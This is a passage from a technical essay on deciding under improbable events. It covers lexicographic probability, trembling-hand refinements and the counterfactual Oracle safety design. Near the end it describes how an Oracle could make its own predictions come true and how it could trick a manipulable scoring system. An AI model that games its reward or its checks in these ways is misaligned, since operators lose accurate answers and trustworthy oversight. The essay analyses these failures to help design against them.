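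In another of Halpern's examples, each number is infinitely more likely than all the smaller ones. An LPS would have to begin with the largest number, and there isn't one. Both examples violate *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. When the rule holds, conditional probability systems again match a suitable class of LPSs, as Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986. But infinitesimals can still describe some preferences that no LPS can.

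*Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) also relates conditional probability to infinitesimals, which it notes allow finer comparisons. Game theorists have since combined the approaches. In *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025), a player has a distribution with infinitesimals for each condition it might observe, similar to Asheim and Perea's system, in which each condition has its own LPS.

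An infinite LPS has a further problem if there is another level between any two of its levels. Two acts can then differ on many levels without there being a first level on which they differ, so neither beats the other. In *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation*, Cruz Sanchez (2016) notes that an agent can then be indifferent between F and G and between G and H, yet prefer F to H. Cruz Sanchez adopts an axiom that rules this out. The same theory allows the agent's attitude to risk to vary from level to level, so the agent could be more cautious about a catastrophic failure than about everyday losses.

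### Other ways to respond to a surprise

An LPS specifies in advance what the agent will believe after any surprise. Economists have proposed several other rules. Dominiak and colleagues describe "ordered surprises," in which the agent has a list of beliefs and, after an event, uses the first one that gave the event a positive probability. They prove that this is equivalent to a conditional probability system.

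Ortoleva's 2012 hypothesis testing model is more general. The agent gives each of its beliefs a weight and starts with the one with the highest weight. If an event occurs to which this belief gave too low a probability, the agent multiplies each belief's weight by the probability that belief gave the event, then adopts the belief with the highest result.

Dominiak and colleagues compare the rules using a coin, and their numbers also fit the relay. Suppose the agent's belief that the relay works has a weight of 1/2, its belief in wear 1/3 and its belief in tampering 1/6. Wear causes a sudden failure one time in eight, and tampering always does. The agent learns that the relay has failed, and then that it failed suddenly:

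| News | Wear | Tampering | Hypothesis testing | Ordered surprises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relay failed | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 | 1/6 × 1 = 1/6 | Wear, so lever A | Wear, so lever A |
| It failed suddenly | 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24 | 1/6 × 1 = 1/6 | Tampering, so lever B | Wear, so lever A |

Under ordered surprises, the agent still assumes wear because wear is higher on the list and doesn't rule out a sudden failure. Hypothesis testing responds better to the evidence but makes the agent less consistent. After the first piece of news, the agent is certain of wear and plans to pull lever A even if the failure turns out to be sudden, but it abandons that plan after the second. The miracle agent also changed course when the ON code arrived, but its original policy already included that change.

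Simple averaging does better here than either rule. An agent that kept both explanations at odds of two to one would give tampering a probability of 1/3 after the first piece of news. Lever B is better when that probability is above 3/13, so the agent would pull B both times.

Hypothesis testing can also lead an agent to discard good estimates. If the agent reconsiders its beliefs after any event less likely than one in a million, it will do so after a one-in-a-billion relay failure. It might then discard a carefully measured estimate of the share of failures caused by tampering, just when it needs that estimate.

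Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, offer an account in which the agent never stops applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Instead, a rare signal makes it doubt what it has been told about the signal. Let σ(*s* | ω) be the stated probability of signal *s* in state ω, and let ρ(*s* | ω) be its probability under an alternative the agent has in mind. If the agent's trust in the stated figures is τ, it updates using

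τ · σ(*s* | ω) + (1 − τ) · ρ(*s* | ω).

With full trust, making a signal a million times rarer in every state has no effect, because only the ratios between its probabilities in different states matter. The relay agent relies on the same property when it ignores how rare failures are. If trust is less than full, the absolute probabilities also matter.

For example, suppose wear and tampering are equally likely, and the agent hears a noise that, according to the manual, is nine times as likely with wear. The agent's trust in the manual is 0.9, and its alternative gives the noise a 1% chance in either case. If the manual gives the noise a probability of 0.9 with wear and 0.1 with tampering, the agent gives tampering a probability of about 0.10 and pulls lever A. If the manual's figures are instead 9 in a million and 1 in a million, the alternative explains the noise much better, so the agent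 gives tampering a probability of about 0.50 and pulls lever B. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed in which people's average beliefs also changed when a signal became proportionally rarer.

In *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025) model an agent who adopts the belief closest to its old one among those that fit the new information. This information can be the news that an event happened or a statement such as "tampering is at least twice as likely as wear". Each agent has its own measure of distance, so agents who start with the same beliefs and hear the same statement can end up disagreeing. This version assumes that every state has a positive probability at the start. Their companion paper covers surprises of probability zero.

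### Who supplies the order

Letting the probability of failure shrink towards zero doesn't by itself settle the order of the levels, because the odds of wear against tampering depend on how it shrinks. If wear has probability *p* and tampering *p*², the probability of wear given a failure approaches 1 as *p* shrinks. If the figures are swapped, the probability of tampering given a failure approaches 1 instead. If both have probability *p*, the odds stay even. A manufacturer that makes relays more reliable by using harder metal reduces wear but not tampering, so tampering belongs on the higher level for its relays.

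Probability theorists call this the *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*. Suppose a point chosen at random on a globe turns out to lie on a particular circle through both poles. If the circle is the limit of ever thinner wedges between two lines of longitude, the point is more likely to be near the equator than near a pole, because the wedges are widest at the equator. If the circle is the limit of ever thinner bands of equal width, the point is equally likely to be anywhere on it. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) concludes that anyone who conditions on an event of probability zero must also specify the larger events that shrink down to it.

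*A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) likewise finds that probability theory alone does not determine the answer, and proposes to settle it with maximum entropy, which means choosing the distribution that assumes the least beyond what is known. If nothing is known about the two causes of failure, wear and tampering, the relay agent gives them equal odds and pulls lever B. But if an engineer lists ten kinds of wear separately, tampering becomes one cause in eleven, and the agent pulls lever A. Someone still has to decide what counts as a separate possibility before applying a principle of this kind.

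An agent that doesn't know the order could consider several possible orders. *Lexicographic Choice Functions* (Van Camp, de Cooman and Miranda, 2017) studies rules that can select more than one option when an agent can't compare them. One such rule keeps every option that is best under at least one lexicographic probability in a set. If the relay agent considers both strict orders, with wear first or with tampering first, it keeps levers A and B and still has to choose between them.

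This rule can also reject a good compromise. Suppose lever C yields 9 if the cause is wear and 19 if it is tampering. A beats C by 10 to 9 when the LPS ranks wear first, and B beats C by 20 to 19 when it ranks tampering first, so the agent rejects C. But if the two causes are equally likely, C has an expected utility of 14, compared with 5 for A and 12 for B. The agent would keep C only if its set also included an LPS with both causes on one level.

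A lexicographic probability system (LPS) gives a rare-event agent a well-defined choice if some level assigns the trigger event positive probability, all acts score the same on every level above it, and the agent can't change the event's probability on those upper levels. The levels must also be ordered so that if two acts differ on any level, there is a first level where they differ. This is always true when there are finitely many levels. Acts can still tie on every level, but then none of the agent's beliefs give it a reason to prefer one act to another.

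The theory does not determine the order of the levels. Blume and colleagues' theorem derives the levels from an agent's complete set of preferences, but a designer has to choose them before the agent has any preferences. In a game, the order can come from assumptions about which mistakes other players are more likely to make. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) uses the same theory to characterise two of the best-known refinements of Nash equilibrium.

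## Equilibrium refinement and the mistakes an agent plans for

Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, faced the rare-event agent's problem decades before AI safety researchers did. The problem arises in game theory because a strategy has to specify a player's move in every situation the game allows, including situations that the players' own strategies prevent. Moves in those situations don't affect expected utility, so a player who maximises it could plan anything for them.

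### A threat that costs nothing

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by switching while the others keep theirs. Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to open a café in a town that already has one. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 0 and the old café gets 10. If it opens, the old café can share the trade, so that the newcomer gets 3 and the old café gets 4, or start a price war, so that the newcomer gets −2 and the old café gets 1.

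In one equilibrium, the newcomer opens and the old café shares the trade. In another, the old café plans a price war if the newcomer opens, and the newcomer stays out. The newcomer can't gain by opening, since it would lose 2. The old café can't gain by dropping its plan, because it never has to carry the plan out. But if the newcomer did open, a price war would cost the old café 3. Van Damme (1991) points out in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* that a Nash equilibrium strategy need not be a best reply at a point in the game that initially has probability zero.

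The old café is a rare-event agent. Its plan affects its own utility only if the newcomer opens, which never happens in the second equilibrium. The plan still matters to the newcomer, who stays out because of it. According to Cruz Sanchez, one lesson of the field is that decisions about unlikely events help determine how people play.

An *equilibrium refinement* is a stricter test that discards equilibria like the second one. Any such test has to deal with a counterfactual, because showing that a move is best means working out what would follow from a worse move that a rational player would never make. Van Damme describes two ways to work this out. One supposes that the players are slightly less than rational, and the other supposes that the description of the game is slightly wrong.

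### Trembling hands

*Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) took the first approach. Players intend to follow their strategies, but each decision carries a small chance of a slip, called a *tremble*, which can lead to any available move. Every point in the game then has a positive probability of being reached. If the newcomer opens by mistake one time in a million, planning a price war lowers the old café's expected payoff by three millionths of a unit, so it should plan to share the trade.

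In a game where each player moves once without seeing the others' moves, an equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect*, or just perfect, if there is a sequence of trembles, shrinking to zero, at every step of which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' trembling strategies. Because the trembles shrink to zero, their overall size doesn't matter, just as the relay's failure probability didn't. But their relative sizes can still determine which strategy is best, and the definition requires only that some choice of relative sizes works.

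Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, thought this too permissive. A game of Myerson's, which Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, uses as a teaching example, shows why. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and both get the number in the cell:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| M | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| B | −9 | −7 | −7 |

The three Nash equilibria are (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R). (B, R) is not perfect, because B and M both give player 1 −7 against R, but M is better by 9 if player 2 plays L by mistake and by 7 if player 2 plays C by mistake.

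The equilibrium (M, C) is perfect. Suppose player 2 intends C but slips to L and to R with probability ε each. Dán calculates that T is then worth −8ε to player 1, M −7ε and B −7 − 2ε, so M is the best reply. The game is symmetric, so C is player 2's best reply if player 1 slips in the same way. Player 1 avoids T, which could give both players their best result, because player 2 might slip to R.

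But R is a much worse mistake for player 2 than L, because against M, R loses 7 and L loses nothing. Myerson's *proper equilibrium* requires players to make worse mistakes much less often. In an ε-proper set of strategies, every move has a positive probability, and if one move is worse for a player than another, the player makes it at most ε times as often. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as ε goes to zero.

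Player 1 prefers M to T only if a slip to R is more than half as likely as a slip to L. Properness requires R to be at most ε times as likely as L, so T is better once ε is below one half. This rules out (M, C) and leaves (T, L) as the only proper equilibrium. Myerson proved that every proper equilibrium is perfect and that at least one always exists.

Without row B and column R, T would never be worse than M and would be better against L, so (M, C) would not be perfect. Adding B and R makes (M, C) perfect, even though no sensible player would choose them, because players can then worry about playing them by mistake.

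### The same tests in lexicographic form

A lexicographic probability system (LPS), the ordered list of distributions from the previous section, can replace a sequence of trembles. Blume and colleagues prove that the two are interchangeable in finite games. With three levels p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub>, the corresponding trembles have the form

(1 − r<sub>1</sub>) · p<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>1</sub> · [(1 − r<sub>2</sub>) · p<sub>2</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> · p<sub>3</sub>],

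where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> shrink to zero. For any finite set of acts, some such sequence gives the same strict preferences as the LPS. In the other direction, every sequence of trembles contains a subsequence that some LPS describes in this way.

They then define a *lexicographic Nash equilibrium*. Each player has a strategy and an LPS about the other players' moves. The top level must match what the others actually do, and any move with positive probability there must be a best choice for the player who makes it, given that player's own LPS. With no further conditions, this allows exactly the Nash equilibria, since a player may have only one level. For two players, the refinements then come from conditions on the lower levels:

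- An equilibrium is perfect if and only if it can be supported by LPSs that give every move of the other player positive probability on some level.
- It is proper if and only if such LPSs can also *respect preferences*, which means that if one move is better than another for the player making it, the other player treats the better move as infinitely more likely.

In Myerson's game, player 1 can justify M with an LPS that puts C on the top level and L and R at even odds on the next. T and M tie on the top level, and M has the higher expected payoff on the next, −3.5 against −4 for T. This LPS doesn't respect player 2's preferences, because L is better than R for player 2 when player 1 chooses M. If L is on a higher level than R, T is better than M for player 1.

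With three or more players, Blume and colleagues also require that all players' beliefs come from one shared LPS and that different players' mistakes be independent in a strong sense. The second condition is delicate because an agent's choices may not reveal whether it treats two improbable failures as independent, as in Halpern's example of the two relays.

The levels sometimes have to overlap. Blume and colleagues give a game whose only equilibrium has player 2 mixing evenly between L and C, which leaves player 1 indifferent between two moves. If the second level contained only R, player 1 would no longer be indifferent and the equilibrium would fail. The second level therefore has to include moves from the top level too, in proportions that keep player 1 indifferent.

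### Beliefs after a surprise

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, make beliefs part of the equilibrium. At each point where a player might have to move, the player assigns a probability to each way the game could have got there, even if the strategies would never lead there. In a *sequential equilibrium*, each player's strategy is the best one from every such point on, given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be *consistent*, meaning that some sequence of trembling strategies approaches the equilibrium strategies, and the beliefs calculated from that sequence by Bayes' rule approach the stated ones.

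In Kreps and Wilson's interpretation, as Dominiak and colleagues report it, a surprised player moves to the second most likely hypothesis about how the others are playing, then to the third if that fails too. Myerson later showed that consistent beliefs amount to a conditional probability system.

Such beliefs guide a rare-event agent only after a trigger event of probability zero has occurred, as with the coin that could land on its edge. The agent's choice then depends on what it believes caused the event.

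Consistency can leave those beliefs unrestricted, as in Cho and Kreps's beer–quiche game. Player 1 is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. Player 2 sees the breakfast but not the type, and decides whether to fight. The strong type prefers beer and the weak type prefers quiche. Player 1 gets 1 unit for the preferred breakfast and 2 more for avoiding a fight. Player 2 wants to fight only the weak type.

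In one equilibrium, both types eat quiche because player 2 would fight anyone who drank beer. To justify this, player 2 has to believe that a beer drinker is probably weak. Dilmé (2024), in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*, supplies suitable trembles: the weak type slips with probability 1/(n + 1) and the strong type with probability 1/(n + 1)², where n grows without limit. When n is 99, for example, the weak type slips one time in a hundred and the strong type one time in 10,000. Someone drinking beer is then weak with probability

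(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.92,

so player 2 should fight. If both types slipped equally often, the figure would be 0.1 and player 2 should not. Strong types would then order beer, and the equilibrium would collapse.

Consistent beliefs do not always have a simpler justification in which a surprised player adopts a single new theory of what strategies the others have been following. Kreps and Wilson claimed that they do, but Kreps and Ramey gave a counterexample in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987). They also found that even when such a theory exists, it can conflict with the assumption that nobody will deviate again.

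In van Damme's account, these theories have each player believe that everyone will act rationally from now on, even after seeing someone fail to. That is a strong assumption for a rare-event agent whose trigger event is a blunder, because it plans only for people who have already blundered, which most players seldom have to do. Suppose lever A yields its 10 on a worn-out relay only if the operator then resets a breaker, and 0 otherwise, while lever B still yields 4. If the operator is sure to reset the breaker, the agent should pull A. But the relay wore out because the operator neglected it, and if that neglect puts the chance of a reset below 40%, the agent should pull B.

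Theorists also disagree about whether players should allow for their own future slips. Perfect equilibrium for games with several moves allows for them, while van Damme's *quasi-perfect equilibrium* allows only for other players' slips. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, object that if mistakes are possible, a player has no good reason to risk one later when it could secure its favourite outcome now. Suppose wear causes all failures and the relay agent pulls the wrong lever one time in a thousand when it waits. In the worlds where the relay has failed, the agent then loses an expected 0.006 units by waiting. An agent that ignores its own slips sees no difference between pulling A now and planning to pull it later.

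### The relay's operator

The relay can become a game if a person causes its failures. The following version and its results are a worked illustration, not taken from the refinement literature. An operator either maintains the relay correctly, neglects it, so that it fails through wear, or tampers with it. The agent pulls a lever without seeing what the operator has done. The operator's payoff doesn't depend on the lever:

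| | Acts correctly | Neglects the relay | Tampers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's payoff from lever A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent's payoff from lever B | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Operator's payoff | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The operator always does best by acting correctly. The agent then gets 0 from either lever, so pulling either one, or choosing between them at random with any probabilities, is part of a Nash equilibrium.

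Now let the operator neglect the relay with probability *n* and tamper with probability *t*. Lever A's advantage is

6*n* − 20*t*,

so A is better if tampering is less than 0.3 times as likely as neglect, and B is better if it is more. Trembles with *t* = *n*/10 support A, and trembles with *t* = *n* support B. Both levers are therefore perfect.

Properness selects lever A. Neglect lowers the operator's payoff by 1 and tampering lowers it by 2, so *t* can be at most ε*n*. Lever A's advantage is then at least (6 − 20ε) · *n*, which is positive when ε is below 0.3. In an LPS, neglect is on a higher level than tampering. The operator's payoffs determine this order, which the designer chooses in the theory of single decisions.

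Lever B is perfect only because the operator's worst option, tampering, is possible, just as (M, C) depends on column R. If tampering were impossible, A would be better in every failure. Lever A doesn't have this weakness. Blume and colleagues prove that if an LPS includes every move on some level and respects preferences, the equilibrium still passes the same test after a player's least preferred moves are deleted.

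Other plausible assumptions about mistakes, however, favour lever B. Harsanyi and Selten studied equilibria in which all mistakes are equally likely, which makes *t* equal to *n*. Assuming that all mistakes are equally likely therefore leads the agent to the opposite choice from assuming that worse mistakes are far rarer, though both assumptions sound reasonable.

### Requiring every tremble to agree

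A choice that is best under all trembles doesn't depend on such assumptions. Okada (1981) called an equilibrium *strictly perfect* if, for every sequence of vanishing trembles, the game with those trembles has equilibria that approach it. The relay game has no such equilibrium. Trembles with *t* = *n* rule out lever A, trembles with *t* = *n*/10 rule out lever B, and either sequence rules out a mixture. Dilmé notes that many games of practical interest also have no strictly perfect equilibrium.

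For a rare-event agent, the test is close to dominance, which was also too weak to choose between the levers. For any cause of failure, some trembles make almost every failure have that cause. So an act can be best under all trembles only if no other act beats it in any kind of failure, which is roughly what dominance requires.

Suppose a designer nevertheless tells the agent to pull a lever only if all trembles agree on it, and otherwise to do nothing. The trembles disagree about which lever to pull, so the agent does nothing. If doing nothing yields a utility of 0 in every case, this default is poor by the designer's own standard, because all trembles agree that lever B is better, yielding 4 after neglect and 20 after tampering. A unanimity rule should at least compare the default with the other acts before falling back on it.

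The agent can also act if the designer can justify a narrower range of trembles. Lever A is better as long as tampering causes less than 3/13 of failures, or about 23%. A small change in what the designer knows can therefore decide whether the agent acts. If the designer knows that the share is at most 20%, A is better under every remaining tremble. If the designer knows only that it is at most 25%, A is better under some trembles and worse under others, so the agent does nothing.

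Kohlberg and Mertens also relaxed the requirement, by letting a solution be a set of equilibria. A set is *stable* if every sequence of small trembles leaves some equilibrium close to it and no smaller set has this property. In the relay game, the stable set contains lever A and lever B, each with the operator acting correctly. Stability would exclude a third lever that paid 3 in either kind of failure, since that lever is never best, but stability doesn't determine whether to pull A or B.

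Kohlberg and Mertens accept such gaps. As van Damme explains their position, a theory of rational play need not settle what happens in situations that won't arise, as long as it identifies the outcome when everyone plays as expected. This is reasonable for most players. But a rare-event agent's utility depends only on those situations, so a theory that leaves them open leaves the agent's whole decision unresolved.

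Dilmé instead tests single outcomes and allows players small losses. An outcome is *sequentially stable* if, for every sequence of vanishing trembles, players can come arbitrarily close to it while the loss from their choices, compared with the best ones, also goes to zero. Every finite game has such an outcome. The test can rule out outcomes in games where players react to what they see. For example, it rejects the outcome in which both types eat quiche, because trembles that make beer a sign of strength leave player 2 with no reason to fight a beer drinker.

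Sequential stability doesn't help the relay agent. Dilmé observes that when players move simultaneously, every Nash outcome is sequentially stable. The agent loses at most 6*n* or 20*t* on average by pulling the wrong lever, and both amounts go to zero as the trembles do, so sequential stability rules out neither lever. Everything a rare-event agent cares about is small on average, so a criterion that tolerates small average losses ignores all of it. The criterion would help only if it applied to the agent's losses given a failure, when the agent loses 6 or 20 by pulling the wrong lever.

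### Whether costlier mistakes are rarer

Properness is the only one of these tests that selects lever A outright, so it matters a lot whether its assumption about mistakes is true. The assumption is plausible if people take more care when more is at stake. Suppose the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the utility it loses, so that a mistake losing 1 has probability *p* and one losing 2 has probability *p*². Lever A is then the better choice for any *p* below 0.3, as in the previous section.

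But some departures from correct play are deliberate. Van Damme also disturbs games by supposing that their descriptions are slightly wrong, and an operator's payoffs are easy to get wrong. Suppose one operator in 10 billion is secretly paid to tamper, and that all tampering comes from such people. If neglect occurs at a rate of one in a billion, tampering is a tenth as likely as neglect, and the agent should pull lever A. If better training then cuts neglect to one in 5 billion without affecting tampering, tampering is half as likely as neglect, and the agent should pull lever B. An agent that relies on properness keeps pulling A because it assumes that tampering is far less likely than neglect, an assumption that becomes less accurate as honest operators become more careful.

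Properness also uses only the order of the operator's losses and ignores the size of the gaps between them. If the operator loses 1 from neglect and 1.000001 from tampering, properness still makes tampering vanishingly rare compared with neglect. Under the exponential rule, with neglect at one in a billion, tampering would be about 99.998% as likely as neglect, and lever B would be far better. Properness would switch to B if the loss from tampering were slightly smaller than the loss from neglect, and would allow either lever if the two were exactly equal. Its choice would therefore be erratic for a designer who can't measure the operator's payoffs that finely.

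Even which mistake is rarer can depend on whether losses are measured before or after a player learns its type. In the beer–quiche game, when player 2 fights beer drinkers, choosing beer by mistake lowers the weak type's payoff by 3 and the strong type's by 1. The weak type's mistake therefore seems rarer, which would undermine the equilibrium where both types eat quiche. But if player 1 plans for both types before learning its own, the weak type's mistake lowers the expected payoff by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the strong type's by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The strong type's mistake is then the rarer one, and the equilibrium is proper.

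A designer should therefore treat properness as a hypothesis about how a particular operator goes wrong. Maintenance records and past cases of sabotage are more direct evidence about it than the operator's payoffs. For the relay, the designer only needs to show that tampering causes less than 3/13 of failures, not that it is infinitely rarer than neglect.

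## Estimating which improbable world matters

In game theory, assumptions about trembles determine how likely tampering is compared with wear. A real agent has to estimate this. The relay agent should switch from lever A to lever B once tampering causes more than 3/13 of failures. If relays fail one time in a billion, that threshold corresponds to a tampering probability of about 2.3 × 10<sup>-10</sup>.

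Some much larger errors do no harm, as these sets of beliefs show:

| Probability of wear | Probability of tampering | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | A |
| 9 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | A |
| 9 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | B |

If the first set of beliefs is true, an agent that holds the second set overestimates failures a thousandfold but still pulls the right lever, because the overall probability cancels out when the agent compares the levers. An agent that holds the third set pulls the wrong lever, even though its beliefs are off by only 4 × 10<sup>-10</sup>.

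Ordinary experience won't reveal the smaller error. There is a 99.9% chance that a million relays will all work, so agents with the first and third sets of beliefs make practically the same predictions and see the same results. A rare-event agent becomes erratic because differences too small to show up in its predictions determine what it does.

A reversal sometimes matters little. If *q* is tampering's share of failures, pulling the wrong lever loses an average of |6 − 26*q*| units given a failure. That is less than 0.3 units when *q* is between 22% and 24%. The loss can be much larger when *q* is more uncertain. If *q* could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the wrong lever loses 3.4 units at 10% and 7 at 50%.

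An agent that maximises expected utility uses its average estimate of *q*. If it thinks 10% and 50% are equally likely, the average is 30%, so it pulls B. If it thinks 10% is four times as likely as 50%, the average is 18%, so it pulls A. With no failures to learn from, the agent has to rely on its starting assumptions to choose between these estimates.

A small sample of broken relays would settle the matter, because the agent needs to know only what share of them were tampered with, not how often relays fail. Suppose the true share is 10% and the agent examines 30 broken relays. The sample would point to lever B only if it contained seven or more cases of tampering, which happens less than 3% of the time. But it takes about 30 billion working relays to produce 30 broken ones, and if the failure has never happened, there are no broken relays to examine.

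The problem disappears if one act is best under every cause, because no mix of causes can reverse the choice. If lever A yielded 21 after tampering instead of 0, the agent could pull it without estimating the probability of either cause. A designer can also make utility constant across failures caused by tampering, which leaves wear as the only trigger event. This works only if the utility function distinguishes wear from tampering.

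### Other causes that could produce the event

Each proposed design has an intended cause for its trigger event, such as a quantum measurement, the random motion of gas molecules or a random draw by a computer. But other things could produce the same effect, or the same record of it. A faulty sensor could log an erasure that never happened. Operators could stage one to test the AI, or run the AI in a simulation where erasures are common.

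If the utility function relies on a log entry, anything that writes the entry counts as the trigger event. Suppose, for illustration, that some rival cause has a probability of one in a trillion:

| Intended event | Probability | Rival's share of the worlds that matter |
|---|---|---|
| An erasure one time in a hundred | 10<sup>-2</sup> | About 1 in 10 billion |
| A one-in-a-billion chance event | 10<sup>-9</sup> | About 1 in 1,000 |
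| A miracle that rewrites the ON code | 8 × 10<sup>-40</sup> | Almost all |

The rarer the intended event, the more the agent's choices depend on rivals that its designers may not have considered.

Armstrong's miracle design is meant to avoid false records by letting utility vary only in worlds with a real miracle, but sensor errors are still a problem in those worlds. When the ON code seems to arrive there, the molecules may have written ON by chance, which has a probability of about 8 × 10<sup>-31</sup>, or they may have written something else that the AI's sensor misreported as ON. If the sensor makes that mistake one time in a trillion, the second explanation is about 10<sup>18</sup> times as likely. The AI should then dismiss the report that the second AI is running and keep planning for a silent one, although the design requires it to reverse its plans at this point.

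Three independent sensors of the same quality would be enough to make it reverse. They wouldn't help against a person who could fool all three at once, or against a simulation, if either had a probability well above 8 × 10<sup>-31</sup>. A shorter code would help more. Molecules would write a 20-digit code by chance about one time in a million, which is far likelier than the sensor's mistake. (All this is inferred from the design's own numbers and is not a published criticism.)

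People's reactions are also part of the improbable world. Armstrong advises designers to consider how people would react to a real miracle, because the AI will certainly consider it. If people sent the ON code and the second AI stayed off, they would probably inspect the wire and send the code again, so the first AI would plan for a second attempt.

Armstrong also sketches a version of the design that uses no physical noise. A program sends whichever of the 2<sup>100</sup> possible signals the AI considers least likely, or the first in dictionary order if several tie. Raising the estimate for any signal makes the program less likely to send it, so the AI's estimates are consistent only if they are all equal. All the signals then tie, so people know that a string of zeros will arrive, while the AI gives that string a probability of 2<sup>-100</sup>. But if the AI's estimate for some other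 string is even slightly lower, the program sends that string instead. Armstrong thinks the physical version is more secure, partly for this reason.

### How the counterfactual Oracle works

The counterfactual Oracle has an advantage over these designs because its trigger event can be fairly common and a machine produces it on purpose. The Oracle gets a reward only if an erasure, E, sends its answer to an automated system instead of people. The operators ask about a quantity F that will become known later, such as a company's share price in three months, and the Oracle answers with a number *o*. After an erasure, the system looks up F in a source chosen beforehand and gives the Oracle a score S(F, *o*), which is the R in the reward I<sub>E</sub> · R.

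The score has to be a *proper scoring rule*, meaning the Oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting its true expectation of F. One such rule is −(F − *o*)². Suppose the price is equally likely to be 10 or 20. Answering 15 always scores −25, while answering 10 or 20 scores 0 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −50, so the Oracle should say 15. A rule that gave one point for any answer within one unit of the truth would not be proper, because answering 10 or 20 would earn the point half the time and answering 15 would never earn it.

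Armstrong and O'Rourke use a general recipe for such rules:

S<sub>g</sub>(F, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (F − *o*) · *g*′(*o*),

where *g* is any smooth, strictly convex function (one that curves upwards) and *g*′ is its slope. Taking *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives 2F*o* − *o*², which differs from −(F − *o*)² only by F², and the Oracle has no influence over F². The same recipe lets the operators ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. If *g* also increases with *o*, the Oracle does best by naming the most probable outcome and stating its probability accurately. The operators can put several questions in one episode by adding up the scores.

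Because the score counts only after an erasure, the Oracle's best answer is E[F | E], its expectation of F given that nobody reads the answer. In those worlds the answer can't affect F, so the Oracle can't make its prediction come true.

An Oracle that people always read can influence the outcome it predicts. Under the profit rule in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with fictional companies, the accurate prediction to publish for a company due to make 6 would be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) describe a more harmful case in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. A trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the prediction bankrupts the company, and the system gets a perfect score for accuracy.

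The Oracle gains nothing from these answers under the counterfactual design. After an erasure the company makes 6, so an answer of 10.5 scores −20.25, while an answer of 6 scores 0. When people read the answer, the Oracle gets no reward, whichever answer it gave. Everitt and colleagues show this with diagrams whose arrows mark what affects what. In the ordinary design, a path leads from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. The counterfactual design has no such path, because the reward depends on a second copy of the world in which nobody reads the answer.

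### Objections to the counterfactual Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke require the automated system to be impossible to manipulate. The Oracle can be rewarded only through that system's response, so it would otherwise have reason to give an answer that tricked the software into awarding full marks. They also require the operators to specify each question fully. If the operators ask whether a medical treatment works, they have to test the treatment after an erasure, or the score won't depend on whether the answer is true.

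The commenter's earlier objection, that the Oracle would describe a world in which its answers had suddenly stopped, also applies here. Frequent, routine erasures would weaken the objection, since people would have learned to manage without an occasional answer, but the operators would lose more answers.

A broader difficulty is that someone must eventually be able to check the answer. Everitt and colleagues give the example of asking how to ensure a healthy climate in 100 years. Waiting a century to reward the system would probably be too slow for training, and following bad advice in the meantime could be very harmful. They describe an alternative by Irving and colleagues in which two systems debate and a person decides which has argued better. The person's decision provides an immediate reward but doesn't guarantee that the winning answer is correct.

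Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth Oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers people believe are safe. People read every answer, so the Oracle can be rewarded in every episode, but self-fulfilling answers become possible again. The design therefore suits questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. For a question about which research project will succeed, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the Oracle's choice and a random one, then rewarding the Oracle for the difference between their results.

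### Learning from very few rewards

An Oracle that can work out E[F | E] by reasoning gives the same answer whether erasures happen half the time or one time in a billion. The answers of an Oracle that learns by trial and error depend on the erasure probability *p*, because only about *np* of *n* episodes can give it any reward. The rest give zero reward whatever it answers, so it can't learn from them which answers are good.

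Armstrong and O'Rourke's small network learned only from erased episodes, and their graph plots its error against the number of erasures, not the number of questions. Getting 500 erasures takes about 50,000 questions if the probability of erasure, *p*, is 1%, and about 500 billion if *p* is one in a billion.

Since the best answer doesn't depend on *p*, designers could erase half the answers during training and far fewer afterwards. This is an inference, and it works only if later questions resemble the ones in training. A later section covers Oracles whose erasure happens only in the model they use for planning, which avoids the wait.

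Reasoning has a cost of its own, because the agent needs estimates to reason with. Even if its arithmetic never rounds small probabilities to zero, they have to come from somewhere. The simplest method is plain sampling, in which the agent runs a simulation many times and counts how often the event occurs. After *n* runs, the typical error as a fraction of the true probability *p* is about

1 / √(*np*).

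For an error of 10%, *np* has to be about 100. An event with probability 10<sup>-9</sup> therefore needs about 10<sup>11</sup> runs, which would take more than three years at a thousand runs a second.

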